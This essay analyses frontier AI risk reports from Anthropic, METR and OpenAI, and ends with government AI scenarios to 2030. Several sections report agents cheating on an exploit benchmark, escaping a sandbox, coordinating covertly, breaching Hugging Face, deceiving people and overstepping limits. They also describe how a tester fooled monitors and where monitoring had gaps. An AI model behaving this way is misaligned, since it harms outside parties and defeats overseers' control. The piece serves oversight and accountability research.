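The limitations that Anthropic lists for the misalignment assessment all concern the models, covering covert capabilities, sudden changes with scale, evaluation awareness and undiscovered context-dependent misalignment. Anthropic does not mention that its list of pathways may be incomplete, although the lists in its reports had changed repeatedly within a year.

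Readers outside the company also cannot tell what Anthropic left out on purpose. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he was initially sceptical of these reports but came to value them because Anthropic disclosed alarming facts when it did not have to. He found the August report moderately reassuring overall, provided that the company was "not silently omitting the worst of it". Readers of the public version cannot confirm that condition, which is close to Claim 7.

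An auditor could test Anthropic's claim that its list of pathways is sufficient by using a method that biologists use to count animals. A separate team would write its own list without seeing Anthropic's. If Anthropic lists eight pathways, the other team lists ten, and six appear on both lists, the estimated total is 8 × 10 / 6, or about 13. The two teams together have found 12, so probably only one or two are missing. If only three pathways overlap, the estimate rises to about 27, of which the teams have found 15. The method assumes that the teams work independently, but people who have read the same papers tend to think of the same pathways, so the estimate would probably be too low. It would still be better evidence than the developer's statement alone.

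### From "very low" to "low"

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed the higher misalignment rating to recent cybersecurity incidents. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during misconfigured evaluations, and AISI reported its own incident with Mythos 5 on 4 August.

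Both disclosures came after the coverage date. The policy allows a report to include later information without guaranteeing that it is complete. Including the incidents was right, because a mid-August report that omitted them would have misled readers. But the rule also gives a developer some freedom to choose which late evidence counts. A short list of all relevant events between the coverage date and publication, including those that did not change the verdict, would remove most of this problem.

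Anthropic also acknowledged that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low", so the change in rating does not mean that a particular measurement crossed a line. The increase in estimated risk may also have been small, because the April update had already put the risk above that of earlier models while keeping the old label. If "very low" meant anything below 0.1%, for instance, a rise from 0.09% to 0.11% would change the rating, but a rise from 0.01% to 0.09% would not. Publishing a rough numerical range beside each label would let readers see which kind of change had occurred.

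The incidents were also difficult to interpret. In a letter to Congress that it later walked back, Anthropic described them as a consequence of the misconfiguration "rather than evidence of misaligned goals". Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, criticised the company for the letter, and Amodei replied that the company could have handled the matter better. The letter is hard to reconcile with a report in which the incidents helped raise the misalignment rating. As with AISI's incident, open access explains only how the models could reach real systems.

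### The threshold for automated research

The rating for automated AI research stayed at "low". Anthropic treats this threat separately because faster AI research could make all the other threats develop very quickly. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company had become noticeably less sure of this rating because its best task-based tests were now too easy for its models.

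Anthropic has reworded the threshold several times. In March 2025 it had one threshold for models that could fully automate entry-level AI research and another for models that could dramatically accelerate progress. Version 3.4 has a single threshold, which a model crosses if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably relate to automated research. There is no longer a threshold for entry-level work, though Anthropic concedes that earlier thresholds that are easier to measure might be sensible.

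"Dramatic acceleration" means as much progress in one year as would otherwise take two. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold, so a developer would need an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in one year to meet the definition. The pace must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation caused much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

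The July revision made clear that the threshold is not crossed when AI only offsets a slowdown in research. Suppose the easy improvements had run out, so that progress would fall to half its old pace without AI but stay at the old pace with it. AI would then be doubling the speed of research, but Anthropic argues that such a trend might continue without accelerating. This exclusion suits a threshold meant to detect runaway self-improvement, but it is less suited to other dangers, because a company in that position would depend on AI for half its progress and might find it hard to stop using a model it distrusted.

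In August Anthropic did not think its models had crossed the threshold. METR spent 11 weeks examining the question, using internal test scores, data on training and interviews with staff. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the threshold already.

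The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the accompanying investigation found that scores on Anthropic's capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Employees who used the most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive. The policy warns against confusing the two measures, since doubling researchers' productivity need not double progress. The gap between 12 and 1.9 supports that warning.

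The estimate of 1.9 is so close to the threshold that the choice of baseline can determine whether the threshold is crossed. METR's comparison period ran from March 2024 to October 2025. If AI was already speeding up research by 10% in that period, progress is now about 2.1 times as fast as it would have been without AI, which is above the threshold. A different calculation favours Anthropic. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's best guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. If the other 20% would have happened anyway, progress without AI would now be about 1.2 times as fast as in the comparison period, and AI would have raised it by a factor of only 1.6.

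The estimate also depends on which models it covers. Adding recent internal models raised it from about 1.7 to about 1.9, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who concluded from her colleagues' report that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold appeared to have been crossed. By then Anthropic had finished training two more internal models, Model 3 and Model 4, which did not exist on the August report's coverage date. METR's finding about progress up to October therefore does not prove that the August verdict was wrong when Anthropic wrote it.

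Anthropic has a legitimate reason to reword a threshold that proves ambiguous, and it records and explains each change. It also benefits when the new wording makes the threshold harder to meet, because crossing it brings stricter expectations for security and monitoring. Whenever a definition changes, Anthropic could apply the old and new versions to the same evidence and publish both results. Readers would then know whether the revision changed the verdict.

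### Biological weapons and the world of 2023

In May 2026 Anthropic also revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to better track "the threat model of concern". The 2025 policy had referred to models that substantially improve the abilities of moderately resourced state weapons programmes. A model now crosses the threshold if a well-funded team could use it to complete the whole process, from designing a weapon to deploying it, without having to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists whom the team would otherwise need. The weapon must be capable of consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse.

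Replacing an expert is a different standard from helping one. If a model halved the time that a team with its own specialist needs, it might help the team greatly, but that would not show that it could replace the specialist. The new test is more specific about who gains the ability, but an assessor who uses only that test could miss a large increase in danger from groups that already have experts. The overall risk rating still has to account for those groups.

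In this definition, "otherwise" means a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023. This fixed baseline avoids the "boiling frog" problem that Ziosi and colleagues describe, because a comparison with 2023 includes the whole increase since then.

Testers cannot recreate the conditions of 2023. They could restrict a control group to old models, but participants may have learned relevant skills with newer ones, and websites and laboratory tools have changed since then. The problem gets worse every year, but Anthropic could reduce it by keeping records of how people performed with the older models and reusing the same tasks.

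The ratings themselves describe absolute risk, so the 2023 baseline does not apply to them. Anthropic may argue that competitors' models make its own contribution relatively small, but it must then describe how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors. If that argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the report.

### Cyber risk and the contractor platforms

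Anthropic's policy has thresholds for misalignment, automated research and two kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Cyberattacks are not among its core threat models. Anthropic's general explanation is that the policy should stay focused on the catastrophic risks the company prioritises most, while its usage policy and other work address further concerns.

That explanation has become harder to accept. In his reply to Calvin, Amodei wrote that Anthropic held back Mythos-class models from general release until June, when it had stronger cyber safeguards, and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. A danger that can delay a product for months seems important enough for its own rating. In the August report, cyber incidents count as evidence of misalignment when a model acts without permission, but there is no corresponding threshold for the danger that a criminal might deliberately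 use the same ability.

Leaving cyber risk out may still be defensible, because Anthropic reserves "catastrophic" for the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and most cyberattacks are far less severe. But this argument needs an estimate of the worst plausible attacks, especially after AISI's results on simulated networks. Campos and colleagues would also expect scientific agreement before a developer leaves out a known risk.

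The other omission from the February report was a gap in safeguards that Anthropic had failed to notice for about nine months. Anthropic first deployed models with classifiers against biological weapons in May 2025. Until April 2026, those classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations with its models, a total of 133 million chats, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). ai.rud.is notes that the company retroactively raised its assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though the rating did not rise above "low".

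The number of chats, though large, is a poor measure of the harm. If one in ten million conversations had involved a serious attempt to get help with a weapon, there would have been about 13 such attempts; at one in a billion, there would probably have been none. The problem in February was more basic, because Anthropic had included the right threat and built a safeguard for it but had assumed that the safeguard covered every place where people used the models.

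An auditor can check this kind of assumption more easily than a forecast. The developer would list every product, contractor platform and internal tool through which people can reach a model, and the auditor would compare the list with access records and confirm which safeguards run on each. The policy requires Anthropic to report departures from the safeguards it has described, but Anthropic can report a departure only after somebody has found it.

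### METR's reviews and Anthropic's replies

METR has reviewed Anthropic's reports since the pilot. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (METR, 2026), which covers the Opus 4.6 report, found the evidence generally clear but recommended additional analysis in places. METR reviewed the version of 11 February and a revised version it received on 3 March, and expected Anthropic to change the public report accordingly.

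In May METR reviewed the February report's section on automated research. It agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but found that a survey of 16 Anthropic employees could not support it. Even if all 16 had been chosen at random and had given the same answer, up to about 19% of the staff could still have disagreed, at the usual 95% confidence level. Employees may also misjudge their own productivity or have an interest in the result.

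METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists some of the non-public material METR used, including five passages missing from the public report, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. A reviewer with such evidence can reasonably agree with a conclusion while rejecting the argument given for it.

Anthropic again responded by preparing changes to its report, and METR (2026) published its original and updated reviews together, with an appendix on the differences between them. Revising a report is a useful way to answer criticism because the developer has to improve the argument, not merely dispute the objection. Readers then need to know which version a reviewer assessed.

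The review of the August misalignment section was more limited. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their work "relatively lightweight". They based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and published it on 20 October, 67 days after the report came out. According to a heading in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

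Anthropic had the right to redact any part of this review or veto its publication. According to Jurkovic and colleagues, it made no redactions, and its comments led to minor changes but did not alter any conclusion. A veto right can still distort the public record, because readers never see the reviews that a developer blocks. If 70% of reviews were favourable and developers blocked half of the unfavourable ones, about 82% of published reviews would be favourable. There is no sign that Anthropic has blocked a METR review, and since several have been published, people would probably notice if they suddenly stopped.

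These terms also differ from those in Anthropic's policy. In a full external review under the policy, reviewers may not disclose confidential information but may otherwise publish freely, including concerns about Anthropic's conduct. The October review did not go through that full process, and METR expected different terms in future. For the November review, Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether important findings depended on the redacted material.

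80,000 Hours reports that Anthropic's redactions in November removed most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure, including most of the evidence that METR found most convincing. METR acknowledged that readers would have to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. A second reviewer with the same access could at least check whether another team would reach the same conclusion.

Critics also object that Anthropic is free to change its own rules. Earlier versions of the policy tied specific safeguards to AI Safety Levels. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi regards this as a way to make the company keep its promises even when they became burdensome, or at least admit that it had broken them. Version 3 instead calls for a strong argument that the risk is acceptable. Anthropic replies that fixed lists of controls were too rigid, and that if it paused alone, the least careful developers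 could set the pace. Amodei likewise defended the changes as necessary for flexibility. Anthropic revised version 3 four times between February and July 2026, so an auditor would first have to establish which wording applied to each verdict.

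## METR's four-company risk report and the attack on Hugging Face

Anthropic chose the pathways and the coverage date for its own risk reports, and METR reviewed the results. METR made such choices itself for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which appeared on 19 May and covers the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally between 16 February and 16 March. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and datasets. Readers can compare the dangers METR described with what happened less than four months after the period it covers ended.

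### Why METR assessed companies

As METR had recognised with GPT-5, an assessment at release can come too late to prevent harm inside the company, and some models are never released. For the new report, METR assessed each company's internal use of AI at a given time, whether or not a release was near, using a process it designed to repeat periodically. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought, the text a model writes as it reasons. They also told METR how staff used and monitored the models and how fast capabilities were improving.

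This approach suits risks from misaligned agents, because an agent's chance of misbehaving unnoticed depends on the permissions the company gives it and how the company monitors it, as well as on the model. METR focused on one scenario, a "rogue deployment", which it defined as "a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission". It considered whether agents could start one and how well it would survive different levels of security and monitoring.

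### Means, motive and opportunity

METR sorted its evidence into means (the harmful actions agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed despite the company's safeguards).

METR assessed means with six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. Agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They did much worse when a task required strategic judgement, stealth or anticipating an opponent.

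The evidence on motive came mostly from real misbehaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports 44 documented incidents, including escapes from test environments, invented results and attempted cover-ups. METR gave little weight to artificial demonstrations of misalignment, such as Anthropic's blackmail experiment. It found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. The 44 incidents show what agents sometimes do, but calculating a rate would also require the number of tasks in which nothing went wrong.

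To assess opportunity, a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic, playing a misbehaving AI model and attacking the software that monitors Anthropic's agents. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But if Anthropic had also monitored the researcher's notes, as it could monitor a model's written reasoning, it would have caught the attack almost immediately. METR thought monitoring a model's reasoning was likely to work because the most advanced models still had to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems.

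METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down.

A rogue deployment needs all three elements, so an assessor can argue for safety by ruling out any one of them. METR could not rule out any of them for small rogue deployments. Its case against highly robust ones relied on the agents' lack of means, the element most likely to change as models improve. METR acknowledged this and expected the plausible robustness of rogue deployments "to increase substantially in the coming months". That forecast gave readers a better idea of how long the verdict would hold than a fixed expiry date would have, although METR attached no number to it.

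### What METR left out, and what the companies could remove

An agent can also weaken human control while running with full permission. It might make a company's software so complicated that no employee can check it any more, or introduce errors into the tests for later models. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) includes such indirect routes by defining loss of control inside a company as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt AI's changes to code, infrastructure, evaluations or deployment in time to prevent serious harm.

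METR's verdict on rogue deployments does not cover the indirect routes. In a thread that Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* reposts, METR describes its focus as agents "intentionally causing harm within an AI company". The report's executive summary does not explain why METR left them out. The reason may be practical, since a tester can check whether an agent can disable a monitor, but a gradual loss of understanding has no clear point at which a test fails. METR had a similar difficulty with sabotage when it assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

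The companies had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on the terms under which METR had evaluated OpenAI's models. They received a draft to comment on a week before publication. However, each company could withdraw silently at any point until it approved the use of its non-public information. Companies could also redact or anonymise that information, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR acknowledged that it depends on good relations with the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

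If a company had withdrawn without readers being told, METR's finding that agents at the remaining companies could start a small rogue deployment would still hold. However, its reassuring finding, that agents could not make such a deployment highly robust, would be weaker evidence about the industry if the company that left had the most capable agents or the weakest monitoring. Nothing suggests that this happened, but under the terms, readers would not have known.

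### The attack

OpenAI's agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. To measure their full ability, OpenAI ran them with reduced safeguards, much as Britain's AISI does in its cyber tests. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and collaborative and never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

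| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 February to 16 March | Period covered by METR's report |
| 20 April | First known case of an agent leaving a stray file on OpenAI's internal software service |
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message there for other agents |
| 19 May | METR publishes its report |
| 26 May | Agents use the service to reach the internet |
| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to the activity, but they let the evaluation continue |
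| 5 to 7 July | OpenAI finds the service compromised, rebuilds it and resumes cyber evaluations |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and set up a new message board |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 19 to 20 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate and to connect its agents with the attack |

OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately. Shivam reports in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 eventually took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They gained administrator-level access by using login details that people had accidentally exposed online and exploiting flaws in Hugging Face's systems, and they copied a limited amount of private data. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

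The agents were trying to cheat on the test. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that most agents had already cheated to get the answer they needed, but believed that the scoring program would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the program did not check this, so the agents' continued attacks on Hugging Face did not improve their scores.

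Some agents reasoned that the activity was clearly unethical and left. Another hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but treated a fellow agent's "GO" message, which set a six-minute deadline, as authorisation and continued.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed a similar problem with misconfigured evaluations. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* notes that this disclosure followed OpenAI's, and Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* links to a report that three companies were breached. Anthropic and OpenAI had both wrongly assumed that a model under test could not reach real systems, though a misconfigured test is a more ordinary fault than the previously unknown software flaws that OpenAI's agents exploited. The incidents later contributed to Anthropic's higher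 misalignment rating.

### The assumptions that failed

OpenAI had tested its isolated environment before the incident. The environment blocked direct internet access but let agents install software through an internal service that could reach the internet. Agents found flaws in that service and sent their own requests through it.

A large group of agents is also more likely to get through such a barrier than a single agent is. If each agent had, say, an independent 0.1% chance of finding a way out, a containment test that observed one agent at a time would put the sandbox's success rate at 99.9%, but there would be a 70% chance that at least one of 1,200 agents would find a way out. The message board then made one agent's discovery available to the rest.

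Isolation mattered so much because OpenAI had few other safeguards in place. It had disabled the classifiers that block dangerous cyber activity, and it did not run its chain-of-thought monitors on these evaluations. OpenAI said in August that it had concentrated monitoring on internal deployments and frontier training runs, which it considered the highest-risk work. METR's exercise at Anthropic had already suggested that monitoring an agent's reasoning could catch attacks that got past other monitors. OpenAI had not extended this safeguard everywhere its models ran, much as Anthropic's classifiers had missed its contractors' conversations.

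After the attack, OpenAI measured how often a model compromised infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT's customers get. OpenAI describes some of these experiments as preliminary, and no outsider has confirmed the figure. A large difference would mean that a release assessment done under customers' conditions can be accurate for customers but badly misleading about how the model behaves in the company's own laboratory.

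The response to warnings was also weak. An internal team noticed the message board and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, responders traced suspicious network activity to ExploitGym and decided they did not need to stop it. The leaders who handled the July outage did not understand the significance of the agents' communication, and OpenAI resumed cyber evaluations two days after opening the security incident. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. Faster detection would not have helped much with the late-May and June signs, because people had already seen them.

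OpenAI's rules also focused mostly on release. Its *Preparedness Framework* required adequate safeguards before deployment for models that reached the "High" level of dangerous capability, and during development only for those that reached "Critical". Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, applied its risk assessment to models deployed externally and only "in some cases internally". Because OpenAI never planned to release the research model behind most of the attack, a review timed to its release would never have happened.

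The behaviours that led to the attack developed during training. OpenAI later searched the records of a training run that contributed to the research model and found that cheating, probing of the surrounding infrastructure and serious unauthorised communication had all increased as training went on. In some cases training rewarded these behaviours because the agent had completed its task. An assessment during training could have measured this increase weeks before the attack. Internal use can also reveal faults that formal tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that pre-deployment evaluations had not caught. OpenAI paused access to that model and built new evaluations from the failures.

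### How much METR had foreseen

METR's findings came closest to the July attack on motive. In spring, it had found that agents overstepped their limits to complete hard tasks but showed no sign of a long-term plan for power, and the July agents were mostly trying to satisfy a scoring program. According to Secure AI Now's advocacy newsletter *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, METR had also named the risk of "collusion" and warned that means, motive and opportunity "could all significantly increase". OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) had also listed long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards as possible sources of severe harm, but as research topics that did not yet meet its criteria for regular tracking.

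The attack only partly fits METR's definition of a rogue deployment. OpenAI's staff had started the evaluations, so the agents were running with permission, but nobody had permitted what they did to Hugging Face. The agents controlled outside servers, though by OpenAI's account the models themselves were still running inside its evaluations. Whether the attack counts depends on whether "permission" refers to running the agents or to what they do. METR could clarify this before its next report, because agents that hijack an approved task may be more common than agents that set up a secret one.

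METR's reassuring conclusion was only that the agents could not withstand an active investigation or a high-priority shutdown, and it held up reasonably well. Once OpenAI investigated seriously, it removed the agents' administrator accounts and closed their message boards within hours. It reported most of the affected models shut down by 23 July, then found one more version still running on 29 July. The July clean-up of the software service had kept the agents out for less than three days, but this does not contradict METR's conclusion, because OpenAI was then repairing a damaged service without realising that a group of agents was coordinating through it. Neither an active investigation nor a high-priority shutdown began until 19 July. The agents had already broken into another company by then, so a rogue group can do serious damage even if it is not robust.

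That damage also fell largely outside the company that METR's scenario considered. The spring summary gave readers reason to expect OpenAI's agents to cheat, break out of a test environment and evade some monitors, but much less reason to expect hundreds of agents from separate tests to work together to attack an outside company. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR researchers who investigated the incident, considered it a large step beyond the misbehaviour of six months earlier. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes her as saying that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". This is an experienced investigator's impression and cannot be read as a probability.

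### What the window and the delay cost

METR published its report 64 days after its window closed. If task horizons doubled every four months, they would have grown by a factor of about 1.4 in that time and nearly doubled by 11 July. The research model that drove the attack belonged to a group of models whose reinforcement learning OpenAI began in May and June, so METR could not have tested it in March.

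Publishing faster would probably not have prevented anything, because a report published on 17 March would have contained the same evidence. If METR had instead extended its coverage to the day of publication, it would have covered the period when the first stray file and the first message appeared. But OpenAI's staff noticed the message board only in late May, so they could not have told METR about it before then.

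The long gap until the next assessment was more costly. METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026, leaving May, June and July without one. About 60 days passed between the first message and the attack on Hugging Face. If such a build-up starts at a random time and lasts d days, and an assessor examines w days out of every T, the chance that the two periods overlap is

P = (d + w) / T

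as long as the result is below 1. With a 60-day build-up and a four-week window, the chance is 24% for one assessment a year, 48% for two and 96% for four. Overlap is also no guarantee of detection, because the assessor still depends on what the company has noticed and is willing to share. A duty to report certain events between assessments, such as any unauthorised internet access by a model, would cover the gaps at less cost than constant assessment. OpenAI's late-May observation would have triggered it.

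After the attack, METR called on companies to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers lead, or at least thoroughly review, investigations of the worst ones. It wanted investigators to be able to run the models involved and examine their training data to find out where the behaviour came from.

The investigation that followed was more limited. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, produced METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI set the terms and confined them to the week of the attack, although the episode lasted two months. The researchers had only a few days in OpenAI's offices. Their 91-page report describes that week in more depth than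 OpenAI's own report, but its scope excluded the missed warnings of May and June, which only OpenAI has described.

The investigators also had far too many records to read by hand, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. Hjalmar Wijk of METR said that the AI analysis was "very credulous" and that the rogue agents' own reasoning often swayed it. The investigators noticed no specific lies by GPT-5.6 Sol but were not confident that they would have detected any. Having another developer's model reread a random sample of the records would be an inexpensive check, although that model may be credulous too.

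### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI stopped all use of the research model on 25 July. In August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the new monitoring, which covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding a concern. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed for the activity it covers.

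An hour is short compared with the attack, in which agents took almost 13 hours to get from one Hugging Face server to administrator-level control of several groups of servers. The rule also addresses the mistake of 27 June, because uncertainty now leads to a pause. But staff who confidently misjudge an alert can still let a dangerous run continue.

Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the July records through its new monitoring system. In the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because OpenAI had used the incident to improve its monitors' ability to recognise this kind of behaviour. An incident on 20 September was a better test because the case was new.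 Isolation failed again when a model in training exploited a network misconfiguration to reach the internet, but the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese technology news report, says that OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

On 29 September OpenAI published guidelines for safer reinforcement learning. They recommend fixing faulty training tasks, penalising models that exploit their test environment, and storing agents' records in a form nobody can alter. They also call for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quotes OpenAI as calling safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admitting that they are hard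 to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines do not cover the use of models inside the company or by customers.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, extends the approach to the whole life of a model. It distinguishes research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one to the next. During research, when OpenAI knows least about a model's alignment, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. It no longer gives frontier models live internet access during training, and it has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the environment or contact agents they should be isolated from. This tests the assumption about separate agents that failed in July. OpenAI also built a control that can stop further output from research models within 35 seconds of an order, without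 needing a separate off switch for each project.

These changes correct the old focus on release, and an assessor could now examine a model at several points before customers see it. The value of the reviews depends on what would make a model fail and who decides. OpenAI states that it "may" discuss its determinations with its Safety Advisory Group, made up of its own leaders, under the oversight of a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. An outside assessor could start with the records of these reviews and look for models OpenAI held back, runs it stopped, and alerts staff dismissed as false alarms.

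## The International AI Safety Report and government scenarios to 2030

OpenAI's new reviews cover a model from research to release, but governments also have to plan for models that nobody has built yet. A new law, a power station or a larger intake of medical students can take years to have an effect, and nobody knows what AI will be able to do by then. Some governments therefore plan with several scenarios, often running to 2030, instead of a single forecast.

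### Britain's five futures

The UK Government Office for Science wrote its first set of AI scenarios in a hurry, for the AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) varies five uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who controls it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how well countries cooperate. The office gave each uncertainty two extreme outcomes, which makes 2⁵ = 32 combinations. It removed the inconsistent ones, which left 13, and experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative, not the five they thought most likely.

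The office also deliberately left out futures with new British policies and futures that are largely benign. It omitted new policies so that officials could test their own ideas against the scenarios. It conceded that the government was unlikely to do nothing until 2030, so the harms in the scenarios show what could happen without British action and should not be read as predictions.

CFG, a think tank, used a similar method with nine yes-or-no questions, which gives 512 combinations. It left out futures in which powerful open-weight models exist but nobody misuses them on a large scale, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers. The number of CFG's scenarios that involve such misuse therefore reflects its priorities, not the size of the risk.

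In June 2026, Britain replaced its scenarios with the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which treats job losses as a sixth uncertainty and adds a more favourable scenario for balance. "AI Disappoints" has become "Slow Burn" because the office now considers AI unlikely to disappoint conclusively. The lowest capability score, 1 out of 5, now means systems substantially more capable than those of 2026, so readers cannot compare scores between the two editions.

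### The OECD's four trajectories

The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review of the evidence chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, came out in February. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a paper by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, describes four ways AI could develop. According to another OECD paper, *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*, this work contributed foresight to the Safety Report's assessment. To the extent that the Safety Report relies on these scenarios for its view of the future, it also relies on evidence that ends in October 2025.

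| Trajectory | Computing power and data | Algorithms | Software task in mid-2030 | Problem-solving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Larger training runs stop paying off, or developers cannot expand them | No major innovation | 4 hours | 2 |
| Progress slows | Growth brings weaker returns and meets bottlenecks | Gradual improvement | 2 days | 3 |
| Progress continues | Growth at current rates, with no serious limit before 2030 | Innovation at the pace of the past decade | 24 days | 4 |
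| Progress accelerates | Growth continues | Breakthroughs, with AI doing more of the research | More than a month | 5 |

The fourth column gives the best AI systems' task horizon at a 50% success rate, which Hobbs and colleagues extrapolated from METR's data. The last column rates problem solving, one of nine abilities, on an OECD scale where 5 is roughly human level and the best systems of late 2024 scored 2. On the fastest trajectory, seven of the nine abilities reach 5, while robotic intelligence and the handling of physical objects reach 4. Each trajectory also has two variants in which abilities develop unevenly, such as "Forgetful AI", which reasons well but cannot retain what it learns on the job.

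The assumptions about computing power are the best supported by data. The computing power used to train frontier models has more than quadrupled each year since 2010. Hobbs and colleagues cite estimates that this could continue until 2030, when a single training run could use 10,000 times as much as GPT-4's. Such a run might need about 6 gigawatts of electricity, compared with roughly 20 for all American data centres, and power supply would probably start to limit growth around then. Training data is a tighter constraint because developers' demand for text is growing faster than the web, so they are turning to video, audio and AI-generated text.

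Algorithms also improved steadily. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, which is equivalent to having 2.8 times as much computing power each year. Actual computing power grew fourfold a year, so the combined growth was about elevenfold a year. If developers could no longer expand their training runs but algorithms kept improving at the same pace, growth would slow to 2.8-fold a year rather than stop. However, some researchers think the best new algorithms only bring gains in very large models, in which case both sources of growth could decline together. Others disagree, and how plausible a stall is depends a good deal on who is right.

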